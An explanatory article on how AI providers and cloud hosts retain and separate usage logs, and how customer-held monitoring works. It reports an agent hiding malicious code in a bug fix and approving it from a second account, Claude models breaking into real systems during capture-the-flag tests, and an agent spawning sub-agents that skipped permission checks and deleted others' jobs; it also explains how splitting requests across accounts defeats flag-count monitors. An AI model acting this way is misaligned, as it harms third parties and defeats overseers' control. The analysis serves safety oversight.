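# Privacy-separated logging of AI usage and outcomes for safety analysis

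## What do AI usage and outcome logs record, and who can hold them?

Organisations that build or use AI models keep records of what people asked, what the models answered or did, and sometimes what happened afterwards. Safety teams search these records for misuse, malfunction and harm. Because the records can also contain medical histories, legal advice or unpublished source code, companies often divide them so that one party keeps the text of a conversation, another keeps the account details, and a third knows the outcomes. Some of the text is not kept once the model has answered. Privacy-separated logging means dividing records this way while still trying to learn from them whether the models are safe.

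A developer is a company that builds a model, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. A deployer is an organization that puts the model to use, such as a bank, a hospital or a software company. Deployers often reach the model through a cloud host, such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and sells access to developers' models.

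### One discharge note and its records

Suppose a hospital runs an AI assistant that drafts discharge notes. A doctor asks for a draft, and the assistant sends a model an instruction and extracts from the patient's chart. The model returns a draft with the wrong dose of a heart drug. The doctor corrects the dose and signs the note, and three weeks later the patient is back in hospital.

A usage log is a record of interactions with a model. Its content is the prompts, responses, files and tool actions, which in this example are the chart extracts, the instruction and the draft. Its metadata describe the interaction, such as the account, the time, the model version, the length, and an automatic classifier's score for signs of misuse. An outcome record covers what happened after the model produced its output, in this case the doctor's correction and the readmission. Custody is control over where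 a record is stored, who can decrypt it and when it is deleted.

| Record | Hospital | Developer, if it sells the model directly | Cloud host, if it runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart extracts, instruction, draft | Yes | Often, for up to 30 days | Depends on the model and the settings |
| Account, time, model version, length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse classifier's score | Usually only through a warning | Yes | Yes |
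| Doctor's correction | Yes | No | No |
| Readmission | Yes, if the patient returns to the same hospital | No | No |

Only the hospital can connect the wrong dose with the readmission. The developer may hold the faulty draft for a month without any reason to look at it, since a misuse classifier would correctly score the exchange as harmless. But the hospital cannot tell whether the same model version makes the same mistake in forty other hospitals.

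Contracts define which data counts as content and which as metadata, so the line is less obvious than the table suggests. OpenAI's "system data" includes account details, usage statistics, billing information, support requests and the structured output schema, a template that makes the model answer in fixed fields. Anthropic's *API and data retention* warns customers in health care to keep patient information out of such templates, because Anthropic caches them separately from the conversation and without the same protections. If the hospital named a field after one patient's rare diagnosis, part of the medical record would be classed as metadata.

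### Four ways to keep records apart

- Different organisations hold them. In the hospital this happens without anyone planning it, since outcomes stay in the hospital's own systems. It can also be a design. When a customer chooses to run Claude on Azure's infrastructure, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains, any retained content stays on Azure, while classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic still operates that service, though, and can review flagged content there. Storing a record on another company's machines does not always hand over control of it.
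- Different parties hold the keys. OpenAI stores some content for customers and lets them encrypt it with a customer-managed key, which sits in the customer's own key management system. This restrains the storing company's staff more surely than its software. As *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out, a program that scans content for misuse has to unlock and read it, wherever it is.
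- Content goes and metadata stays. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even for customers whose prompts and responses it does not store. An analyst can then count how often an account set off a classifier, but cannot reread the conversations to find out whether the classifier was right.
- Content stays put and only aggregates leave. The hospital could compare readmission rates after AI-drafted and human-drafted notes on its own computers, and send the developer two percentages. How well that protects patients depends on the size of the groups: a rate for a ward with one such patient is a fact about that patient.

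An arrangement can use several of these at once. A hospital might hold the content and the key, let a developer's software scan the content, and release only a monthly count of errors.

### The ordinary arrangement: OpenAI's API

Most deployers reach a model through an API, the interface by which their software sends requests and receives answers. OpenAI's documentation describes in unusual detail what data the company stores from its API. OpenAI sorts this data by purpose. Abuse-monitoring logs help the company enforce its usage policies and may contain prompts, responses, and metadata derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Application state is the data a feature needs in order to work, such as an uploaded file or a conversation that the customer wants to continue later.

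OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or a third party from harm. It keeps application state for about ten minutes when a customer's program collects a response in the background, but keeps files and saved conversations until the customer deletes them. The Responses endpoint, one of the main ways to call a model, keeps application state for 30 days unless the customer changes the setting. A hospital that used the default settings could therefore have the same discharge draft in both stores. OpenAI does not train on the data in either store unless the customer opts in.

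Customers who want less retention need OpenAI's approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs, except in rare cases involving images and files, but does not change how application state is stored. Zero data retention (ZDR) excludes content from the logs in the same way and also turns off storage on the main conversation endpoints, even when a request explicitly asks for it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that the company does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request and that its staff cannot review them. In exchange, customers under either setting take responsibility for making their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

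"Zero" has exceptions, and some of them are easy to trigger by accident.

- Some features need storage and ignore the setting. Batch jobs, uploaded files, fine-tuning and saved conversations are all outside ZDR. If the hospital sent its discharge notes overnight as a batch, OpenAI could hold them as application state until someone deleted them.
- OpenAI scans images and files on arrival for child sexual abuse material, and keeps any image that its classifier flags so that a person can check it. This applies under every retention setting. OpenAI gives a legal reason: it must report apparent material of this kind. A false alarm over a clinical photograph of a child would put that photograph in front of a reviewer.
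- OpenAI can declare particular models ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, after written notice. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. Under Private Retention it keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and shuts out human reviewers unless the law requires review.
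- Outside services follow their own rules. If the assistant calls a third party's tool, OpenAI's promise does not cover what that third party stores.

To save computation on repeated prompts, OpenAI may also keep encrypted numerical representations of them for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model.

Anthropic's terms are broadly similar, with a wider exception for suspected abuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a default of deletion within 30 days for API content, up to two years for content that its classifiers flag as a violation, and up to seven years for the classifiers' scores. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, however, the company retains no conversation content by default, except for its strongest models, which require 30 days' retention. A customer who needs certainty has to go by the contract. The two-year period for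 flagged content applies even under zero data retention (ZDR), so a classifier's mistake can lead Anthropic to keep a conversation for up to two years when it would otherwise have deleted it immediately.

Hospitals in the United States can instead sign a business associate agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires when an outside company handles patient data. Anthropic offers this as an alternative to ZDR. The arrangement protects the data with encryption, access controls and audit logs, but does not include immediate deletion. This difference matters for safety analysis because the agreement leaves a protected record that authorised people may be able to consult, while ZDR generally leaves nothing.

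### When a cloud host sells the model

Many hospitals and banks buy a model from a company that already runs their computers. The model's developer may then have no access to their prompts or outputs. For example, Microsoft runs the OpenAI models on Azure in its own environment, does its own abuse monitoring, and does not make prompts or outputs available to OpenAI.

Microsoft monitors usage in stages. Classifiers label harmful text and images and grade their severity. A second system looks for patterns in a customer's use, such as repeated attempts to get round the model's safeguards. If something looks wrong, Microsoft may have another AI model check a sample of the prompts and outputs, without storing them. If that check gives a low-confidence result or is unavailable, a Microsoft employee may read the material. Microsoft requires secure workstations and a manager's approval for each access,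 and reviewers for models deployed in the European Economic Area work there.

This policy is less extensive than the one in Microsoft's 2024 *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, under which Microsoft stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. Approved customers can limit it further through modified abuse monitoring on Azure. Microsoft then neither stores content for review nor lets employees read it, though automated checks may still run as each request is processed. Customers can confirm the change in the Azure portal, where "ContentLogging" is set to "false". Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review, and it may ask a customer to turn human review back on if the automated checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse.

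The developer sees only commercial information, or nothing. Microsoft hosts some other companies' models as the data processor (the party that handles data on the customer's behalf). For these models, it withholds prompts and outputs from the developer but may share the customer's contact details and volume of use, according to its *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. The developer could learn that a hospital sends many requests without knowing that they concern discharge notes.

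Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for selling access to models, runs each developer's models in dedicated AWS accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. How much traffic AWS itself keeps depends on the model. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for full zero data retention, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, which belong to Anthropic's most capable class, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days.

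Customers on Bedrock choose a retention mode, and each model has a minimum. AWS's *Data retention* lists them in rising order of permission:

- "none": AWS writes no content to durable storage.
- "default": the model's own policy applies, and AWS may keep content for safety purposes.
- "aws_review": AWS may also have people read the content, if the developer makes that a condition of access.
- "provider_data_share": an older mode that once allowed AWS to pass content to the developer.

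If the hospital has chosen "none" and someone calls Claude Fable 5.2, Bedrock rejects the request with an error. Choosing "aws_review" does not make AWS keep content for a model such as Claude Opus 4.8, which permits "none". AWS is less clear about which requests people may read. Its description of abuse detection mentions possible human review of flagged traffic, whereas its retention documentation allows review of any request to the models that require it.

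The last mode on the list is left over from a short period after Fable 5 arrived in June 2026. Bedrock customers could then use the model only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) noted that content had stayed inside AWS for every earlier model on the service. AWS now does the reviewing and no longer shares content with any developer, so a hospital that relied on a description from that summer would be wrong about who holds its data.

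A hospital also can't tell who can read its notes from the name of its vendor's cloud host alone, because the same host may sell one model as its own service and another on behalf of the developer. Microsoft states that Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft's platform and is the data processor. AWS offers both Bedrock, where AWS is the processor, and a separate Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic is the processor. According to Anthropic, Google Cloud likewise has one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages.

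Some buyers care a lot about this difference. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Microsoft for this reason, and a German engineer who finds OpenAI's models on Azure much easier to get approved. These remarks come from Reddit and LinkedIn, and the complaint was partly about geography, since Microsoft offered no European processing zone for Claude. They are still consistent with the contracts, under which Microsoft holds the logs for OpenAI's models and Anthropic is responsible for the logs for Claude.

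### Why customers want the records apart

The discharge note concerns a patient who has no contract with the developer and may not know that the developer exists. The hospital owes that patient privacy even if the developer's safety team wants to see the note. Doctors and lawyers are also bound by professional secrecy and may have no power to let an outsider read the file. Microsoft offers modified monitoring partly for customers who conclude that they "don't have the right" to permit storage and human review. A developer's promise not to train on their data is not enough for hospitals, law firms and banks, because the developer would still have the data.

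Organizations also have secrets to protect. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 over the 30-day retention rule because it was worried about sensitive corporate data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the same model to avoid exposing the questions. A stored copy would have been enough to compromise the tests, even if nobody at Anthropic meant any harm.

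Stored records can also leak, and each additional copy is another that an intruder could steal or a court could order someone to produce. Deleting the developer's copy removes that exposure permanently. Moving it to the customer removes the exposure only for the developer, and the hospital's own security may be worse. Logs can still exist under ZDR. Anthropic, for example, advises customers on Microsoft's platform to log their own activity for at least 30 days at a time so that they can investigate problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to build on such customer-held records, OpenAI with a system that scans them automatically and Anthropic with a programme that stores data in infrastructure "controlled by the customer, not Anthropic" (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*).

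## What harm goes unseen when every request is checked alone and then deleted?

Under ZDR, a developer stores no content, but its classifiers still read each request while the model processes it and can block harmful ones. The check often covers more than one message, because a request to a chat model usually includes the conversation so far. But it can't compare today's conversation with last week's, or one account with another.

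Checking each request alone and then deleting it matters little when a single request reveals the harm, as a request for a nerve agent recipe would, but some harm shows only across several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might routinely ask any of these questions.

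### Patterns that span many requests

- Repeated attempts. Among the reasons that Anthropic gives in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* are attacks in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. A classifier that sees each variation alone has no way of knowing that it is the three-hundredth.
- Long campaigns. Spying on a government or extorting money over stolen data involves many separate tasks, such as researching an organisation, writing scripts and sorting files. Plenty of people do each of these for good reasons.
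- Stolen credentials. An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer's software to the developer. Whoever steals it can send requests in the customer's name. The theft may show only as a change in behaviour, for example when an account that used to summarise invoices starts probing computer networks, and a developer can't see a change without some record of what came before.
- Agents that do harm in small steps. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent on the live internet tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and approved the change from a second account that it also controlled. Proposing a fix and approving one are both routine.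 The attack becomes obvious once someone connects the two accounts.

### Counting flags

A calculation with invented rates shows how much a developer can gain by examining requests together, and how easily it can lose that gain. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of ordinary requests and 5% of an attacker's.

A single flag is weak evidence when attackers are rare. If one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, every account sends 200 requests, and the check flags 1% of ordinary users' requests and 5% of the attacker's, then ordinary users produce about 2,000 flags and the attacker about 10. Only about one flagged request in 200 comes from the attacker.

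Counting flags by account works much better. Over 200 requests an ordinary account collects 2 flags on average, and the attacker's collects 10. If each request has the same chance p of a flag, independently of the others, the number of flags in n requests follows a binomial distribution:

P(at least k flags) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests out of n. With an alarm at 8 flags, the formula gives a 0.787 chance of catching the attacker and a 0.001 chance of a false alarm on an ordinary account, or about one false alarm among the 1,000 accounts. Nearly half of all alarms would be real, compared with one flag in 200.

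Now suppose the attacker spreads the same 200 requests over four accounts that the developer can't link. Each account gets 2.5 flags on average, close to what an innocent account gets over 200 requests. Each has about a 0.3% chance of reaching 8 flags, and the chance that at least one of the four does is 1.3%.

The developer could make the alarm more sensitive and set it off at 4 flags in any block of 50 requests. That recovers much of the loss, at a price:

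| Attack | Alarm | Chance of catching at least one of the attacker's accounts | Chance of a false alarm for an ordinary account over 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 requests from one account | 8 flags in 200 | 79% | 0.1% |
| 50 requests from each of four accounts | 8 flags in 200 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 50 requests from each of four accounts | 4 flags in 50 | 67% | 0.6% |

With a million ordinary customers, the more sensitive alarm would go off for about 6,400 instead of about 1,000. Catching one of the attacker's four accounts may also leave the attacker with the other three. If the developer could link the accounts, for instance through a shared payment method or because all four asked about the same target, it could add up their flags and get back to 79% with the original alarm.

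Assuming that flags are independent makes the alarm look better than it is. An attacker's requests tend to resemble one another, so a classifier that misses one may miss most of them. Ordinary customers also differ in how often they are flagged. A security company whose legitimate work is flagged 5% of the time would set off the alarm exactly as often as the attacker.

This arithmetic needs only the classifier's results and some way of linking accounts, and Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results for ZDR customers. Flag counting is therefore a reason to keep metadata, not prompts. An analyst needs the text itself to tell the security company from the attacker, or to search old traffic for a kind of misuse that the classifier didn't yet recognise. In Houze's example there might be no flags to count, because neither conversation would necessarily draw one.

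### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In April 2026, Anthropic finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, according to the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks (Anthropic, 2026). Since June 9, 2026, customers who use its strongest models, which it now calls Covered Models, have had to accept 30 days' retention of their prompts and outputs, whichever platform they use.

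A Covered Model is one that Anthropic considers a substantial step up from earlier generations and riskier if misused. By late November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Fable and Mythos models with the same number share an underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards and is generally available, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners. Other Claude models stay under their existing terms. Nothing changed for consumer subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic was already storing.

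Automated systems scan the retained content for signs of harm. By default, no Anthropic employee can read it, but a small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled path. Anthropic records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot suppress or change. After 30 days, the company automatically deletes the content unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it. Eligible customers can add audit logs of access and their own encryption keys.

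These restrictions on curious or careless employees are fairly strong, but they are vaguer about when a review may take place. Anthropic gives an automated flag as an example of a reason to open a conversation and doesn't say it is the only one. A tamper-proof log helps a customer only if someone other than the reviewers reads it.

According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the retention requirement overrides existing zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements. Customers with these agreements kept them for older models but had to give them up wherever they wanted the new ones. A company that buys directly from Anthropic can turn on retention for one workspace, a separate area within its account, and keep ZDR in the rest. On Microsoft's platform, it needs a separate subscription to do this. A hospital could therefore use Fable for its software team and keep its clinical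 notes on an older model under ZDR. It could not use the strongest model on those notes without a copy being stored, even if it had negotiated ZDR before June.

Anthropic defended the rule in its August 2026 risk report. One reason it gave was that some campaigns look harmless one request at a time. Another, according to ai.rud.is, was that intruders hijack a customer's account or key and use the model against that customer's own systems, employees or clients. Anthropic had seen such attacks in real use, and had caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time. These cases are the most direct evidence for the rule, and they involve harm to the same customers who object to it. But several cases are few to justify a requirement for every customer, and it is unclear whether Anthropic needed the text or could have caught the attacks using scores and traffic volumes.

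### How customers reacted

The company expected complaints, and in the risk report, which Axios quotes, it predicted that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Days later, OpenAI instead reaffirmed zero retention for its most capable models and previewed Private Safety Processing, its system for scanning records without reading them.

By then Microsoft had restricted Fable 5 for its own staff, and the ARC Prize Foundation had declined to run its verified tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation said it would publish verified results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. So a rule that Anthropic introduced for safety also deprived the public of an independent measurement of the model's abilities. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses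 declined the model, but gives no figure.

Anthropic says the companies it consulted generally understood the reasons for retention, but that many still found it hard to accept, particularly in regulated industries. A shorter retention period would not help companies bound by professional secrecy, because their rules concern who reads the material.

Anthropic changed course when it released Fable 5.1 at the end of August. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves, and offered eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on the Fable models until that system was ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal, but its headline overstates the change. In late November, 30-day retention was still the default for every Covered Model. According to Anthropic, the temporary exception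 covers Fable but not Mythos, and applies to a customer's own internal business applications. Companies that build products on Claude can offer it to their business customers only under terms agreed with Anthropic. Classifiers still check every request as it comes in, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception, for example after misuse.

For these customers, Anthropic is temporarily doing without the stored content that it called essential in August. Limiting the exception to internal applications reduces one danger, because the public can't reach the model through them. It does little about stolen keys, because a company's ZDR also covers anyone who steals its key. The developer keeps no more of the thief's prompts than it would have kept of the company's.

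### What stored records have exposed

The best-documented cases come from Anthropic's own records, and they support the argument for retention unevenly.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole a target's AI keys from its software vendors. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Under a 30-day retention rule like the one for Covered Models, an investigator who caught the thieves on the last day could still have read what they did on the first.

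In another case, a Russian espionage group used Claude to build hacking tools, send deceptive emails and sort stolen data. Checks on single requests should have had a fair chance of catching some of this, such as rewriting malware until security software stops detecting it, but requests to register a web domain or organise exported email don't look harmful on their own. Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted or planned to target. A classifier's score would not have revealed those names, so even when metadata justifies closing an account, it may not be enough to warn the victims.

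Stored records have also become more informative as attackers delegate more of the work to AI agents, because the log of an agent's actions comes close to being a log of the attack. In November 2025 Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks autonomously, and by September 2026 it had found the same practice among every class of attacker it investigated.

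These campaigns support the June 2026 rule less than they first appear to. The rule does not apply to the models the attackers used, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, because they are not Covered Models, and customers can still use them under ZDR. Only one case of misuse that Anthropic described involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that was an attempt to copy the model's abilities by collecting its outputs. Anthropic points to the stronger safeguards on those models, and it may be right.

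#### Contractors without classifiers

The value of keeping content is clearest in a case where the metadata was missing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not apply the classifiers that block biological weapons requests to traffic from the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. This traffic included some 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the logging of their flags, according to ai.rud.is, so there were no flags to count.

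Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the transcripts it still had for dangerous requests. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. A check on each request would have been the right safeguard here, but it wasn't running. Anthropic could check the requests afterwards because it had stored their text; account numbers and timestamps would not have been enough. It also needed text much older than 30 days.

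The result is reassuring about that traffic, as far as one model's review can show, but less so about the company's controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that it is now more likely to have other, similar problems it doesn't know about.

#### Break-ins during safety tests

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

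Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company discovered three incidents involving six test runs. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 stored test runs for anything similar, and it identified all three incidents within a day. In four of the six runs, Claude had extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

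Without the stored runs, these break-ins might never have been discovered. The earliest dated from April, so a 30-day limit would have deleted the records before anyone thought to look. There were few privacy reasons to delete them, since they contained test exercises and no customer conversations.

Yet Anthropic had held the evidence since April without noticing it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to doubt the company's assurance that its monitoring would catch a seriously misbehaving model. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, for most evaluations, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact. ai.rud.is puts the sampling rate for the relevant traffic at 0.2%. If a monitor picks single requests at random at that rate, it has about a one-in-three chance of picking at least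 one request from a run of 200, and a 6% chance of picking at least two. To find a pattern across requests, an analyst has to sample whole runs or whole accounts.

Reading more also creates a problem, because people can follow up on only a few alerts. In Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, a filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, and about 50 cases a week then reach a human reviewer. Mowshowitz points out that the filter also discarded most of the genuine cases in two categories.

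There is disagreement about whether checks on single actions would have been enough to stop the break-ins. Anthropic ran the tests without its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the break-ins. If so, the incidents are weak evidence that cross-request analysis is needed. US Representative Greg Casar objected in a letter to the company that nobody outside it can evaluate this claim while it withholds the logs.

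The exercises were also an unusual setting for checking single actions. The models had been told to guess weak passwords, and doing so became a crime only because the computer belonged to someone else. A monitor would have needed information about which computers were part of the exercise, which a longer history might not have included. In line with this, Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the action runs, and it asks outside testers to give their monitors the permitted scope of each exercise.

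#### An agent that nobody logged

Anthropic once had to investigate an incident without any record because the employee's AI use was not being logged. The employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of these deleted a large number of other jobs, and Anthropic learned of it from the damage.

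A check at the moment of action could have stopped the agent from deleting jobs that weren't its own, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has since added controls that very likely would have. Those controls can't show what the agent was trying to do. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but the company has no record to confirm this.

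## How can a developer monitor logs that the customer holds?

A developer can leave the records with the customer and have its own software read them. The software compares related interactions, so it can find patterns that checks on single requests miss. It sends out only a safety signal, which is a short message containing, for example, an alert's category and severity. OpenAI previewed a system of this kind, Private Safety Processing (PSP), in August 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) about two weeks later.

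OpenAI's rollout is further along than Anthropic's. OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on September 22, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide for companies that buy AI services. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed "ZDR with PSP" as a setting that approved customers could configure. Anthropic had promised broad availability for the fall, but in late November its page on Covered Models still said that EFS "will roll out in phases". The request form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, however, describes the rollout as under way and warns that applying does not guarantee access. Many of the customers for whom Anthropic designed EFS were therefore probably still using the temporary zero data retention it had offered them.

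### One request through Private Safety Processing

Suppose a hospital has ZDR with PSP, and someone using its OpenAI account asks which weaknesses attackers commonly exploit in the software that schedules operations. OpenAI's announcement and Convective's summary of the implementation guide describe what happens next.

1. Before any of this, the hospital sets up storage in its own account with Amazon or Microsoft. It has to configure that storage so that nothing deletes the monitoring records early.
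2. The model answers the question. OpenAI's classifiers check the exchange by itself, as they do under ordinary ZDR.
3. A classifier may refer the exchange for further review, or a sampling policy may select it. If neither happens, PSP saves no record of it.
4. If either happens, the system encrypts the prompt and the response and writes them to the hospital's storage, with an expiry date 30 days away.
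5. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the place where the record sits, but no copy.
6. Automated systems later examine the record together with related ones. Suppose that a week after the first question, the same account asked how to keep remote access to a server without setting off alarms. Side by side, the two exchanges might look like preparation for an attack.
7. If the systems identify a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The hospital receives the full alert and can look up the conversations in its own records.

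OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't open the conversations, even after an alert. If the hospital wants to appeal, or to explain that the questions came from its own security team, it can send OpenAI the relevant material.

How much the system can detect depends heavily on the third step. Both questions in the example could come from an ordinary administrator, and perhaps neither would lead to a referral. The software could then compare them only if the sampling policy picked both. A policy that selected one request in ten at random would pick both only one time in a hundred. A longer campaign is easier to find, because the same policy would have a 61% chance of picking at least two of 20 unremarkable requests. At a sampling rate of 1%, that chance would fall below 2%.

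OpenAI may sample more cleverly than that, for instance by saving more from accounts that have already drawn attention. It can also use a very sensitive referral classifier, because a needless referral takes up little more than some of the customer's storage. But PSP still keeps less than Anthropic's 30-day rule, which covers every prompt and output. That is better for privacy, but investigators who want to check old traffic for a kind of misuse that nobody was looking for at the time could search only what a classifier referred or the sample included.

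If the index shows which accounts had exchanges referred, and when, OpenAI could count referrals by account without decrypting anything. OpenAI could also notice when a customer had deleted a record too soon, because the index entry would point to a missing record.

### What the customer's key controls

Encryption with a customer-managed key usually involves two keys. According to OpenAI's overview of Enterprise Key Management, an existing product for stored content, OpenAI generates a data key to encrypt the content. It then asks the customer's key service to encrypt that data key with a master key that the customer manages. Anyone who later wants to read the content needs the customer's service to decrypt the data key.

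PSP can give customers similar protection. Convective reports that when a customer turns on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. Without these keys, the customer depends more on its control of the storage.

The monitoring software can't work unless the customer's service unlocks records for it. The hospital can therefore stop the monitoring by disabling the key, and it can usually see when the key has been used. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer's cloud provider logs every operation that Anthropic performs with the key. From such a log, the hospital could learn that a program unlocked 400 records on Tuesday night, but not what the program did with the text.

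OpenAI said in August that it was also developing a version that stores the records on OpenAI's own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. This would suit a customer that does not want to run the storage itself. It would also make the keys much more important, because the customer could no longer stop access by closing its storage account.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

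Anthropic's system starts from the 30-day rule and changes where the data is stored. If the hospital runs its assistant on Claude Fable 5.2 with EFS, the monitoring data can go to the hospital's own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The hospital sets the encryption keys, access rules and audit logging. Anthropic plans to offer equivalent controls to customers who buy Claude through one of those cloud companies.

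Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic, in which new activity enters as the oldest drops out. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked the customer's credentials. Anthropic does not give the window's length in its announcement, but its ordinary rule for these models is 30 days. A 30-day window would never contain more than two steps by an attacker who took one every three weeks.

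When the software finds something, it sends a flag to the hospital, whose staff read the conversations and decide what happened. Anthropic chose this design after consulting more than 100 customers, many of which work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, inside information about companies or reports on drug safety. The customers wanted human review, because a person can confirm real misuse and clear up false alarms, but they wanted their own employees to do it.

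Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate choices, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* also points out. A hospital that moved the data to its own storage but did not choose fully automated review might still allow Anthropic's reviewers to see it. Anthropic quotes one organisation that says it helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", but the announcement does not include those conditions.

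Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers who store the data pay their cloud provider for storage, reads, writes and egress (the transfer of data out of the provider's network or region). Since the listed costs include egress, Anthropic's software probably reads at least some of the data outside the customer's storage environment. In that case, the hospital would hold the only lasting copy, but the text would still travel to another computer for analysis.

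#### What Anthropic learns from a flag

OpenAI has stated what it receives from an alert. In its announcement, Anthropic promises that flags go directly to customers and that "their people take it from there", but it doesn't specify whether Anthropic also gets the category, a count, or nothing.

In a statement that Anthropic published, Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, says the bank keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". A company that operates a detector would normally want to know at least how often it goes off, if only to notice when it has broken. This is a reason to expect some reporting back to Anthropic, but it isn't evidence that any takes place.

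Anthropic can also act on its classifiers' results. It says its enforcement systems still apply to all traffic under the temporary ZDR arrangement, so it can close an account over a request that looks dangerous on its own. It is less clear whether Anthropic could close an account over a pattern that its software found only in the customer's stored records, although finding such patterns was its main argument for storing records.

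### OpenAI's fallback settings

When OpenAI withdraws ZDR from a customer for a particular model, it uses either Private Retention, which bars human review unless the law requires it, or Safety Retention, which lets staff read flagged content. OpenAI holds the records again in both cases.

Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off", is the broader of the two. OpenAI's documentation requires advance written notice but does not require the customer to be under suspicion. For the Responses endpoint, the encrypted logs can include flagged content and a sample of requests. The selection thus resembles the one in ordinary PSP, but OpenAI holds the records.

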